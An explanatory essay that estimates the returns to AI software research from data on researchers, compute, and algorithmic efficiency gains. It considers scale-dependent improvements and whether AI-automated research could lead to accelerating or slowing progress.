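This estimate of research effort combines three inputs: human researchers, experimental compute, and the computing power that runs AI models as research assistants. The growth rate of effort is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of the budget. If those shares are 30%, 60% and 10%, and the inputs grow at 0.8, 1.2 and 3.0 a year, effort grows at 0.24 + 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.26 a year. The formula assumes that 1% more of every input produces 1% more effort. This is compatible with some work being duplicated, because lambda already accounts for duplication.

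A company may misjudge what its inputs are worth. The shares then reflect what its managers believe speeds up research, which is still useful information, though less reliable.

The growth rates in the formula should measure growth in quantities rather than in spending. Ho and Whitfill used the number of staff, but for computing power they used spending, which grows more slowly because a dollar buys more computing each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, a rate of 1.41 a year. Using that rate instead of 1.3 raises the growth of effort to 1.23 and lowers r to 0.90. This adjustment may overcorrect, because the 17-fold figure includes the computers that serve ChatGPT's users.

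### Three times a year or ten times

The growth of efficiency is much less certain than the growth of effort. The figure of 1.1 a year, which means that the computation needed for a given result falls to a third each year, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho collected later estimates and concluded that tenfold a year was a better guess, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho added that this guess might change from day to day.

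The essay also lists a median of 16-fold from Aaron Scher (2025) and a threefold figure from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). Cunningham and colleagues give the latter result as 3.5-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a central estimate of sixfold.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Growth rate | r, staff and computing power (effort growth 1.15) | r, staff alone (0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
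| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | × 3 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 1.3 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | × 3.5 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | × 6 | 1.79 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Ho's 2026 best guess | × 10 | 2.30 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Scher | × 16 | 2.77 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

By the simple ratio, raising the yearly gain from threefold to tenfold doubles estimates of r, from just under 1 to 2. Ho writes that the change should raise them several-fold, but the increase is smaller because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain.

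The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's tenfold guess also includes post-training, which turns the model into an assistant or teaches it to reason step by step. Early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. Developers have released too little information about post-training computation for anyone to measure the trend reliably.

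They also differ in how much progress they attribute to computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models on a single scale of capability and estimates how far extra computation moves a model up that scale when the training method stays the same. The estimates come from three families of Llama models, which Meta released in several sizes. Based on the Llama 2 family, software efficiency grew fourfold a year. Extra computation helped less in the Llama 3.1 family, so more of the progress must come from better software, and the estimate rises to 20-fold a year. The paper gives no clear reason for the difference.

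Fixed-target estimates rely on too few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. If this were a trend, efficiency would grow fivefold every month, or about 240 million-fold a year. Analysts discard such cases, but less obvious flukes can remain in the data.

The low estimates could be too high as well. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. At a growth rate of 0.12 a year, r would be about 0.1.

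Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That rate of 0.94 a year gives an r of 0.81, though gains may be larger for today's much bigger models. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Prices also depend on hardware costs and profit margins, so this rate can't replace the growth of software efficiency in the ratio.

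Even if tenfold is right for recent years, r may not be 2. Ho is unsure how fast software improved before post-training became important. If progress sped up from threefold to tenfold while effort kept growing at the same pace, the field is no longer in balanced growth. Reasoning models may have made new easy improvements available, as the neural network did for Stockfish, and the ratio would then overstate r until those improvements ran out.

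### Staff, chips and spending up to 2026

More recent figures show that research inputs are still growing very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

| Measure | Period | Yearly growth | Growth rate |
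|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff | 2022–2025 | × 2.3 | 0.85 |
| Electrical power of OpenAI's computers | 2023–2025 | × 3.1 | 1.13 |
| OpenAI's computing power | 2023–2025 | × 4.1 | 1.41 |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | to 2026 | × 3 | 1.10 |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 2023–2026 | × 4 | 1.39 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2024–2026 | × 2.5 | 0.92 |

All the computing figures include work for customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Research computing therefore grew more slowly than the total. If research's share fell from 70% to 50%, for example, research computing grew 3.2-fold in 2025 while the total grew 4.5-fold.

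Research computing also includes the final training runs of released models, which are more production than research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that these runs were a small part of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with 90% going to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

Headcounts have a similar flaw, because they include sales and support staff. Epoch AI's employee counts show OpenAI growing 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic threefold. Combining these rates with each company's spending on computing, and keeping the weight of 0.67, gives effort growth of 0.91 for OpenAI and 1.29 for Anthropic. The choice of company affects r, but less than the efficiency estimate does. If efficiency grows threefold a year, r is 1.2 on OpenAI's figures and 0.85 on Anthropic's; if it grows tenfold, r is 2.5 and 1.8.

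Total research spending would be a better guide, but outsiders have only partial figures. Epoch AI has split the expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into categories such as research computing, other computing and staff. For Anthropic, it relied on press reports, which put training costs at $4.1 billion and implied total expenses of $9.7 billion in 2025, and it could not separate out staff costs. Other analysts have used public filings to estimate several companies' spending on research computing, but Cunningham and colleagues found no figures that track total research spending over time.

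The leading developers' computing power can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a developer whose computing power grows three- or fourfold a year is taking a larger share. That share can still rise, because Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power goes to other uses. If the leading developers' share stopped rising, their computing power would grow at about 0.92 a year. With staff still growing at 0.85, effort growth would drop from 1.15 to 0.90, and the steady rate of software progress would fall by about a fifth.

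### Research outside the leading companies

OpenAI's researchers build on ideas from universities and from other branches of AI. Ho and Whitfill suspect that company-only estimates of r are too low because academic research grew more slowly. Companies' rising share of the world's large computing clusters supports their view. If 40% of the relevant effort came from outside the companies and grew at 0.4 a year, total effort grew at 0.85 a year instead of 1.15, which raises the estimate of r from 0.96 to 1.3.

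The correction is smaller if outside ideas matter less than you would expect from their number. An improvement that a university team tests on a small model may fail on a large one, and few universities can afford to run the larger test. Ho and Whitfill raise this objection themselves.

The paper count probably has the opposite error. It covers academic work fairly well but omits many people at the companies, where effort grew faster, so 1.9 is likely too high. The count also omits computer vision papers, but this matters less because the number of vision researchers grew at about the same rate as the number of language papers.

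The OpenAI estimate also leaves out rival companies. OpenAI had about 28% of the computing power of the five leading American developers at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimates. If its rivals' research grew faster, as Anthropic's spending suggests, then the field's total research effort grew faster than OpenAI's, and r is lower.

### Spending on data

If efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would rise a million-fold in six years. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, and Ho finds the two models' algorithms too similar to explain a gain that large. Better training data could account for much of the gain. Developers once trained on barely filtered web pages and now use carefully processed text, much of it written by other AI models.

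The revenue of Surge AI, a data supplier, had passed $1 billion by August 2025, which is one sign of the effort involved. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, including simulated tasks for models to practise on. Better data would also help explain why models improved in the year before Ho's essay even though training computation grew little.

Measuring effort by staff and computing power leaves out spending on data, while the efficiency figure includes the gains from it. The effect on r depends on how fast that spending grew. If data took 20% of the research budget and spending on it grew at 2.0 a year, total effort grew at 1.32 a year and r falls from 0.96 to 0.83. If spending on data grew at only 0.5 a year, r rises to about 1.1. The recent boom among data suppliers suggests that the spending grew fast and that estimates of r are therefore too high, but Cunningham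 and colleagues found hardly any figures on what companies spend on data.

Analysts could instead remove the gains from data and estimate r for algorithms alone. They would then also have to exclude the researchers and computers used to improve data, and nobody outside the companies knows how many there are.

Some apparent gains from data come from computation that isn't counted. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training computation. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the computation that went into the larger model. Distillation can't fully explain fast progress, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded distilled models and still estimated that efficiency grew sixfold a year.

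Some gains from data may also run out sooner than others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering pre-training text gives a one-time boost, while developers may be able to keep buying or generating more post-training data.

### AI systems as research staff

Headcounts also leave out AI systems that write code and run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on such assistants rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June and about $600 a day by late August. At 250 working days a year, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year per researcher.

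Leaving out AI labour makes r too high if AI labour grew faster than the other inputs. But even 100-fold growth adds little to a spend-weighted measure while the input is a small part of the budget. If coding assistants went from 0.05% to 5% of research spending in those six months, they would add only about 0.10 to the yearly growth of effort. Cunningham and colleagues start from effort growth of 1.10 and an r of 1, so this addition would lower r to 0.92. If the assistants had reached 20% of spending, they would add about 0.40 and lower r to 0.73. Cunningham and colleagues leave AI labour out of their calculation because they don't know its share of spending, which they suspect is still small.

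Spending could also understate what the assistants contribute, since budgets adjust slowly to a tool that improves every few months. The alternative is to measure how much more researchers get done. If AI doubled each researcher's output over two years, the effective staff would grow at 1.20 a year instead of 0.85. With a weight of 0.33 on staff, this would lower r from 0.96 to 0.87.

Nobody has measured that increase well. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers reported getting 1.4 to 2 times as much done, and another in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report and considered it weak evidence. Its reasons included the sample size, the survey's framing, and earlier research showing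 how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Records of finished work avoid that problem, though they cover only programming. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on about 8% one year later.

AI labour was negligible in 2023, so adding it to the effort figures while keeping an efficiency rate from before 2024 would make r too low. A fair estimate for 2026 requires efficiency growth from 2026, which is hard to measure because outsiders have been unsure how much computation went into most leading models since 2024.

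Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask AI companies to publish the training computation of recent models. They also ask for staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers, yearly research spending with a matching price index, and how much computing power goes to experiments and to AI research assistants. They found no public data on how much companies spend on AI research assistants or how fast that spending is growing.

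## Does more computing power keep exposing easy improvements?

Researchers eventually run out of easy improvements to one kind of system, but AI researchers rarely work on one kind for long. The computation that goes into the largest models has grown about fourfold a year, and a method that is useless at one size may be valuable at a size a thousand times larger. If each new scale of hardware makes new easy improvements possible, growing computing budgets have increased the measured growth of software efficiency, which would slow if the budgets levelled off. This effect adds to the one in the previous section, where computing power counted as research effort because researchers need it for experiments.

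Suppose one method needs N² steps to process N examples and another needs 1,000 × N. With 100 examples, the first takes 10,000 steps and the second 100,000, so a researcher would reject the second. With 10,000 examples, the second is ten times as fast, and with a million it is a thousand times as fast, without any new invention. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, use a similar comparison and think it plausible that machine learning works the same way, with some improvements helping at every size and others being adaptations to bigger computers.

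Improvements of the second kind are scale-dependent, meaning that they save more computation on larger systems. Larger systems can also make whole lines of research worthwhile. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives the example of training models to reason step by step, which would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2.

### Two estimates for image recognition

Much of the interest in this idea comes from the gap between the two published growth rates for image recognition, 0.52 and 0.92 a year.

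The lower rate comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They trained open-source versions of later networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest for Hinton's team. AlexNet included the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. To count the operations each network needed, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the operations per image by the number of images processed. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which gives the 16-month doubling time.

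Erdil and Besiroglu instead used the published results of many networks, at whatever size their developers had trained them. They fitted an equation for effective computation, with all quantities in logarithms:

effective computation = constant + 0.159 × years since 2012 + 0.154 × actual computation

A year of progress therefore had the same effect as raising the natural logarithm of computation by 0.159 / 0.154, or 1.03, which means using 2.8 times as much computation. This is equivalent to doubling computation about every eight months, and the average doubling time across resampled versions of the data was nine months. A matching equation for training data showed no clear improvement over time, so the progress mostly reduced the amount of computation needed rather than the amount of data.

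The fixed target could miss improvements that depend on scale. A new method counts only if it helps a network reach AlexNet's modest accuracy, and the networks that do so need less and less computation as methods improve. The fitted model includes much larger networks. If this difference in size explained the whole gap, only 0.52 of the 0.92 would be available on hardware of a fixed size. Some forecasters have cut their estimates of r in the same proportion. For computer vision, this would lower r from 1.44 to 0.81, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the explanation is right.

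### Other reasons for the gap

If software efficiency had doubled every nine months for seven years, the computation required would have fallen about 650-fold, compared with the 44-fold reduction that Hernandez and Brown measured.

Erdil and Besiroglu blame part of it on the low target. They used their model to calculate how the rate depends on the accuracy that analysts choose, this time counting only a network's first guess:

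| Target accuracy | Time for the required computation to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The last row is so extreme because an early network might not reach 88% with any amount of computation. But AlexNet's first guess was right about 63% of the time, and at that level the model still gives less than eight months, half the time Hernandez and Brown found. So the low target explains very little in this model. The table doesn't rule out scale as the cause, because the model assumes that a year of progress saves the same proportion of computation at every size. If large networks gained more than small ones, the model would spread the difference over all of them and make progress at AlexNet's level look too fast.

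Hernandez and Brown tested this better by repeating their measurement with a harder target, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50. The computation needed to reach it fell tenfold in four years, which they report as efficiency doubling every 17 months. The computation needed to match AlexNet also fell about tenfold over the same period. If new methods helped mainly at larger scale, progress should have been faster at the harder target. They had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the target, and were surprised how little it changed. The similar rates are the best evidence against the scale explanation in image recognition, although the comparison covers only two networks and ResNet-50 was small by later standards.

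The two studies also handled old networks differently. Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet with modern software and better starting values, which made it look more efficient than the original and reduced the measured gain. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded such re-implementations. They say that better software libraries may have helped the newer networks in their own data. A faster library performs the same operations in less time, so this would affect only the networks whose computation they estimated from training time rather than by counting operations.

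Small decisions about training had large effects too. Hernandez and Brown often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold by changing the learning rate gradually instead of in sudden steps. The learning rate controls how strongly each batch of examples alters the network. If AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, losing 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold. Shrinking ResNet-50 to a size better suited to AlexNet's accuracy made it 2.1 times as efficient. A network designed for a large task can look inefficient at a small one because nobody has adjusted it, even if the ideas behind it work at both sizes.

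The periods also differ, since the higher estimate includes networks from after 2019. These include the first image-recognition systems based on the Transformer, a design that researchers had developed for language. Erdil and Besiroglu mention an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy trained a miniature version with no more computation than a network from 1989 had used. It performed poorly, as one would expect if the improvement depends on scale. But Karpathy also added other modern techniques to the 1989 network and cut its errors by more than half, without extra data or computation.

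The gap may also not be real, because the interval around the nine-month estimate is wide. Scale may explain some of the difference, but this evidence alone does not justify cutting r by almost half.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

The evidence for language models is much more direct. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues retrained small models with and without particular improvements to find out where the supposed 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 had come from.

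Researchers started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They replaced one component at a time with an older version, retuned the learning rate, and compared how much computation each model needed to predict text equally well.

| Improvement | What it changes | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Adam instead of plain gradient descent | How training adjusts the model | 1.7- to 1.9-fold |
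| Normalising before each main step, not after | How the model keeps its internal numbers in range | 1.9-fold |
| Rotary position encoding | How the model keeps track of word order | 1.4-fold |
| SwiGLU activation | The formula that each layer applies to its inputs | 1.2-fold |
| RMSNorm | A simpler way to normalise | 1.1-fold |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of adjustments changes during training | Under 1.05-fold |

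These gains are small, and they overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.3, whereas multiplying the separate results would predict a factor of 3.4. They also found that papers proposing an improvement usually report a larger gain than later comparisons do. Multiplying the published gains together would therefore greatly overstate the total.

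The estimate of about a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, came from other studies. The experiments did not test better training data. Altogether, the experiments and other studies could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, leaving a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

They then trained models of different sizes. Before Transformers appeared in 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than the LSTM at the smallest scale and 26 times less at a larger one. Epoch AI places these two points at about 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 operations, so a thirtyfold increase in computation made the Transformer's advantage about four times as large.

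The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows because, in the fitted curves, tenfold more computation removes about 19% of a Transformer's avoidable prediction error but only 14% of an LSTM's. Error falls at almost the same rate for the modern Transformer and one built in the style of 2017, so the improvements since then save about the same proportion of computation at every size tested.

A second scale-dependent improvement was a better way to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase for larger models. Under their formula, a budget 100 times as large would go to a model about 29 times as big, trained on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that model size and text should grow roughly equally, about tenfold each in this case. At large budgets, the old formula wastes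 more computation as the budget grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting it reduces the computation needed by a factor of less than ten for most budgets in use today.

### How much of the gain depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total gain for large models by extending their curves along Epoch AI's trend line for the training computation of notable models. Their estimate was 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, of which the two scale-dependent improvements contributed 2,700-fold. That is 89% of the total when measured in logarithms, which convert multiplied gains into sums. A later revision lowers the total to 3,360-fold but leaves the share almost unchanged, at 88%.

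Cunningham and colleagues summarise the paper as showing progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

| Estimate | Total gain, 2012–2023 | Gain per year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small scale, Cunningham and colleagues' summary | about 100-fold (calculated) | × 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Large models, revised version | 3,360-fold | × 2.1 | 0.74 |
| Large models, original version | 6,930-fold | × 2.2 | 0.80 |
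| Large models, Cunningham and colleagues' summary | about 22,000-fold (calculated) | × 2.5 | 0.92 |

The calculated totals suggest that the summary figure of 1.5-fold comes from the most that Gundlach and colleagues could account for at small scale, and the figure of 2.5-fold from the earlier estimate they set out to explain. Their own results for large models are a little below 2.5-fold, and the small-scale rate could be below 1.5-fold.

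The difference changes the conclusion about returns to research. If effort grew at 0.6 a year, as the count of language papers implies, r is 1.3 with the original frontier estimate and 0.7 with the small-scale rate.

All the frontier figures are extrapolated far beyond the measurements. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, while the trend line reaches about 10^23 by 2025, roughly a million times as many. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured result at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or from 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year over eleven years. The range is far wider if that result isn't held fixed.

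The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because few researchers have studied how to train large ones. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slopes. In a similar case, researchers long thought that plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap. In earlier work on slopes, one study found that Transformers for speech also improve faster with scale than LSTMs, but another found little difference between several designs for translation.

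Even if the extrapolation is right, it supports a slightly different idea from the one at the start. Gundlach and colleagues identified two discoveries, made in 2017 and 2022, that became more valuable as developers bought more computing power, rather than a new set of easy improvements at each scale. The effect on measured growth is similar, but once the discoveries had been made, extra researchers would have done little to speed up this part of the progress. This part belongs in theta in the Jones law, rather than in the returns to effort, and a growth-rate ratio that ignores it makes r too high.

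### Choosing a baseline

With scale-dependent improvements, the measured rate depends on which older method analysts compare new models with.

Suppose a new method replaces an old one in year 0, and a small refinement that year doubles the new method's efficiency at every size. After that, nobody discovers anything. Developers quadruple their computation each year, and each quadrupling doubles the new method's advantage over the old one.

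| Year | Computation used | Advantage over the old method | Advantage over the new method without the refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 4 | 16-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 | 16 | 32-fold | 2-fold |
| 3 | 64 | 64-fold | 2-fold |

Efficiency doubles every year (a growth rate of 0.69) when measured against the old method, but does not grow at all when measured against the unrefined new method. If research effort grew at 0.5 a year, the simple ratio would give an r of 1.4 with the first baseline and zero with the second. The first rate is correct, because the old method would have needed 64 times as much computation by year 3, but it reflects hardware purchases after year 0 rather than the work of researchers.

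Gundlach and colleagues also show with their own results that measured efficiency growth depends on the baseline. The efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to grow by about 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the same models keep a constant twofold advantage, so the growth rate is zero.

To predict what researchers will add next year, a forecaster should therefore compare new models with recent ones. But most long records begin with methods that developers have since abandoned. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as only weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to the future. That caution is reasonable because developers may discover other methods with the same property.

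### Progress at a fixed scale

In several cases, software has improved quickly even when analysts hold the scale fixed. Progress in those cases should have been slow if software improved mainly because systems got larger.

The most striking gain is in matching GPT-2, where Cunningham and colleagues measure a 700-fold reduction in training time between 2019 and 2026. That rate, 0.94 a year, is close to the usual estimates for the largest models. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs contributed nothing to it. The gain is hard to reconcile with the previous experiments on small models, where four improvements made since 2017 together saved only a factor of 1.3.

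Some of the difference may come from size, since the full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained. Better training text could also explain part of it. Researchers competing to reach one well-known target can also tune everything to it, which OpenAI had no reason to do in 2019.

Training can also get faster without using fewer operations. DawnBench, an earlier public contest, invited teams to train an image-recognition network to ResNet-50's accuracy as cheaply as possible. According to Hernandez and Brown, the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. The number of operations needed for the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold in four years, so most of the saving must have come from better chips, lower rental prices and programs that kept the chips busier. If the GPT-2 figure includes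 gains from keeping chips busier, it overstates the fall in computation, though those gains would still help people who want to run AI systems on fixed hardware.

A comparison at a much larger scale supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that used the same amount of training computation and scored much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho estimates how much extra computation an older GPT model would have needed for that score, and gets an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year, or a growth rate between 0.69 and 1.6. The higher score did not require a larger training run, though this is only one pair of models and much of the newer one's score may come from better data.

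A single ratio between two dates can't show whether progress at a fixed scale is slowing down. The networks that successively matched AlexNet with the least computation provide a more detailed record:

| Network | Year | Total reduction since AlexNet | Reduction since the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3-fold | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11-fold | 2.6-fold |
| ShuffleNet, version 1 | 2017 | 21-fold | 1.9-fold |
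| ShuffleNet, version 2 | 2018 | 25-fold | 1.2-fold |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44-fold | 1.8-fold |

Efficiency grew at about 0.73 a year from 2012 to 2014, 0.53 from 2014 to 2017, and 0.37 from 2017 to 2019. Growth slowed, as one would expect if researchers were using up the easy improvements for a task of fixed difficulty.

The efficiency gains shrank even though the field was growing. Hernandez and Brown report that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, a rate of 0.29 a year, and that the number of computer vision authors grew about twice as fast. Dividing the average efficiency growth of 0.52 by these rates gives an r of 1.8 for investment and 0.8 for authors. Neither rate measures the effort that went into reaching AlexNet's level of accuracy more efficiently. AlexNet was the only one of the networks that developers had tuned for that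 level, and most developers had moved on to harder problems, so part of the slowdown may reflect a loss of interest.

The same shift of attention makes it hard to say what would have happened without hardware growth, because much of the progress at small scale may be a by-product of research on larger systems. Batch normalisation, for example, cut the computation needed to train one of Google's image-recognition networks 14-fold, and Hernandez and Brown credit it with a share of the gains at AlexNet's level. GPT-2 can also benefit from techniques that developers found while building models thousands of times more expensive. Progress measured at a fixed scale therefore shows that people can use the improvements on a small budget, but it doesn't show that they could have discovered them on a small budget.

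### What slower hardware growth would do

The results for language models allow a rough estimate of how much growing scale adds to measured efficiency growth. If efficiency improves at 0.41 a year at a fixed small scale and at 0.80 a year for large models, growing scale contributes the difference, 0.39. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the computation used for these models grows 4.2-fold a year, which is a continuous rate of 1.44. Dividing 0.39 by 1.44 shows that each unit of growth in computation adds about 0.27 to the measured growth of software efficiency.

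| Yearly growth in training computation | Measured software growth (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 4.2-fold | 0.80 |
| 3.3-fold | 0.73 |
| None | 0.41 |

If growth in computing power slowed to 3.3-fold, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the total stock of AI chips, the measured rate of efficiency growth would fall by less than a tenth, and a halt would cut it by about half. The GPT-2 record suggests that even a halt would reduce efficiency growth much less, since efficiency at that fixed target has grown at 0.94 a year. Both calculations assume that researchers would keep finding improvements at the same pace, which is doubtful if they also had no additional computing power for experiments.

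## What does this imply if AI does the research?

Until now, research effort has grown because companies hired people and bought hardware. If AI systems do the research, better software also increases research effort, because the same chips can run more AI researchers.

Suppose AI supplies all the effort and computing power, C, stays fixed. Effort is then C × A, and the Jones law becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(lambda − beta)

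Improvements still get harder to find, so growth speeds up only if AI labour grows faster than the difficulty. This happens when lambda is larger than beta, which puts r above 1. If lambda is smaller, r is below 1 and growth slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(beta − lambda) times as long as the one before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a separate model with a similar threshold.

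### When each doubling needs more work

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the threshold with an example in Forethought's 2025 analysis. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. The same hardware can then run two systems, which write two papers a month. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how much more work the next doubling needs.

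| Doubling | AI systems at work | Papers needed if work triples | Months | Papers needed if work grows 1.5-fold | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 5th | 16 | 162 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.6 |

If each doubling of efficiency requires three times as much work as the last, it takes 50% longer, because the number of AI systems only doubles. This corresponds to an r of about 0.63. If the work grows 1.5-fold, r is about 1.7 and each doubling takes 25% less time than the last. The doubling times then add up to eight months, at which point the equations give infinite efficiency. If the work exactly doubles, r is 1 and every doubling takes two months.

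Real software would not become infinitely efficient after eight months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord points out that each cycle of the feedback loop takes time, because developers have to build a new system before it can help with the next one. If each cycle takes at least, say, a week, only a limited number fit into eight months. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each cycle may bring a larger gain than the last.

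Training is the slowest part of the loop today, and can take months for the largest models. Eth and Davidson expect developers to use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make training three times as fast and leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Ord expects training time to eventually reach a minimum.

### If past effort grew faster than assumed

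Forecasters estimate r from the past, so any undercount of effort carries over into their forecasts. The next table starts from computer vision, where the number of authors grew at 0.64 a year and r is about 1.4. It assumes that AI takes over the research, the first doubling takes a month, lambda is 1 and r stays constant.

| True past growth of effort | r | Time for the second doubling | Efficiency after one year (calculated) |
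|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 1.4 | 25 days | Infinite before month 6 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 30 days | × 4,100 |
| 1.28 | 0.7 | 41 days | × 46 |

An analyst who missed half the growth in effort would predict runaway progress when progress would in fact slow down. But even in the bottom row, the first year brings a 46-fold gain. Eth and Davidson compare a roughly 30-fold gain with the recent yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software, hardware and spending combined.

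The burst comes from the large one-off rise in effort when AI takes over. If r is 0.5 and effort suddenly rises tenfold, the extra effort eventually makes the software 3.2 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. That provides 3.2 times as much AI labour, which raises efficiency by another factor of 1.8, then 1.3, and so on. Multiplied together, these factors come to 10. If r were 0.8, the total would be 10,000, and if r were 1 or more, it would have no limit.

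Lambda determines how quickly these gains arrive. With the value for chess, 0.39, a tenfold rise in effort would initially make progress only 2.5 times as fast.

### Adjusting r for fixed hardware

Eth and Davidson think r is currently between about 1 and 4. They start from the estimates for computer vision and other fields, then raise them because training efficiency doesn't capture some kinds of progress. New capabilities might double r, and so might improvements that combine with better training, such as methods that let a model work faster.

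They then reduce the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which hardware stays fixed, because researchers could no longer keep increasing the number of experiments they run or find improvements that only work on larger systems. The size of this reduction is a judgement, and they see ways around the problem. Small experiments may often be enough, since OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. The authors consider lasting acceleration "at least decently likely", but can't be confident either way.

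In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden put a number on each adjustment:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Further gains after the main training run | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| No larger systems to work on | 1.7 |
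| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

Each adjustment multiplies the previous figure, so undercounting the growth of effort in computer vision makes the final estimate too high in the same proportion.

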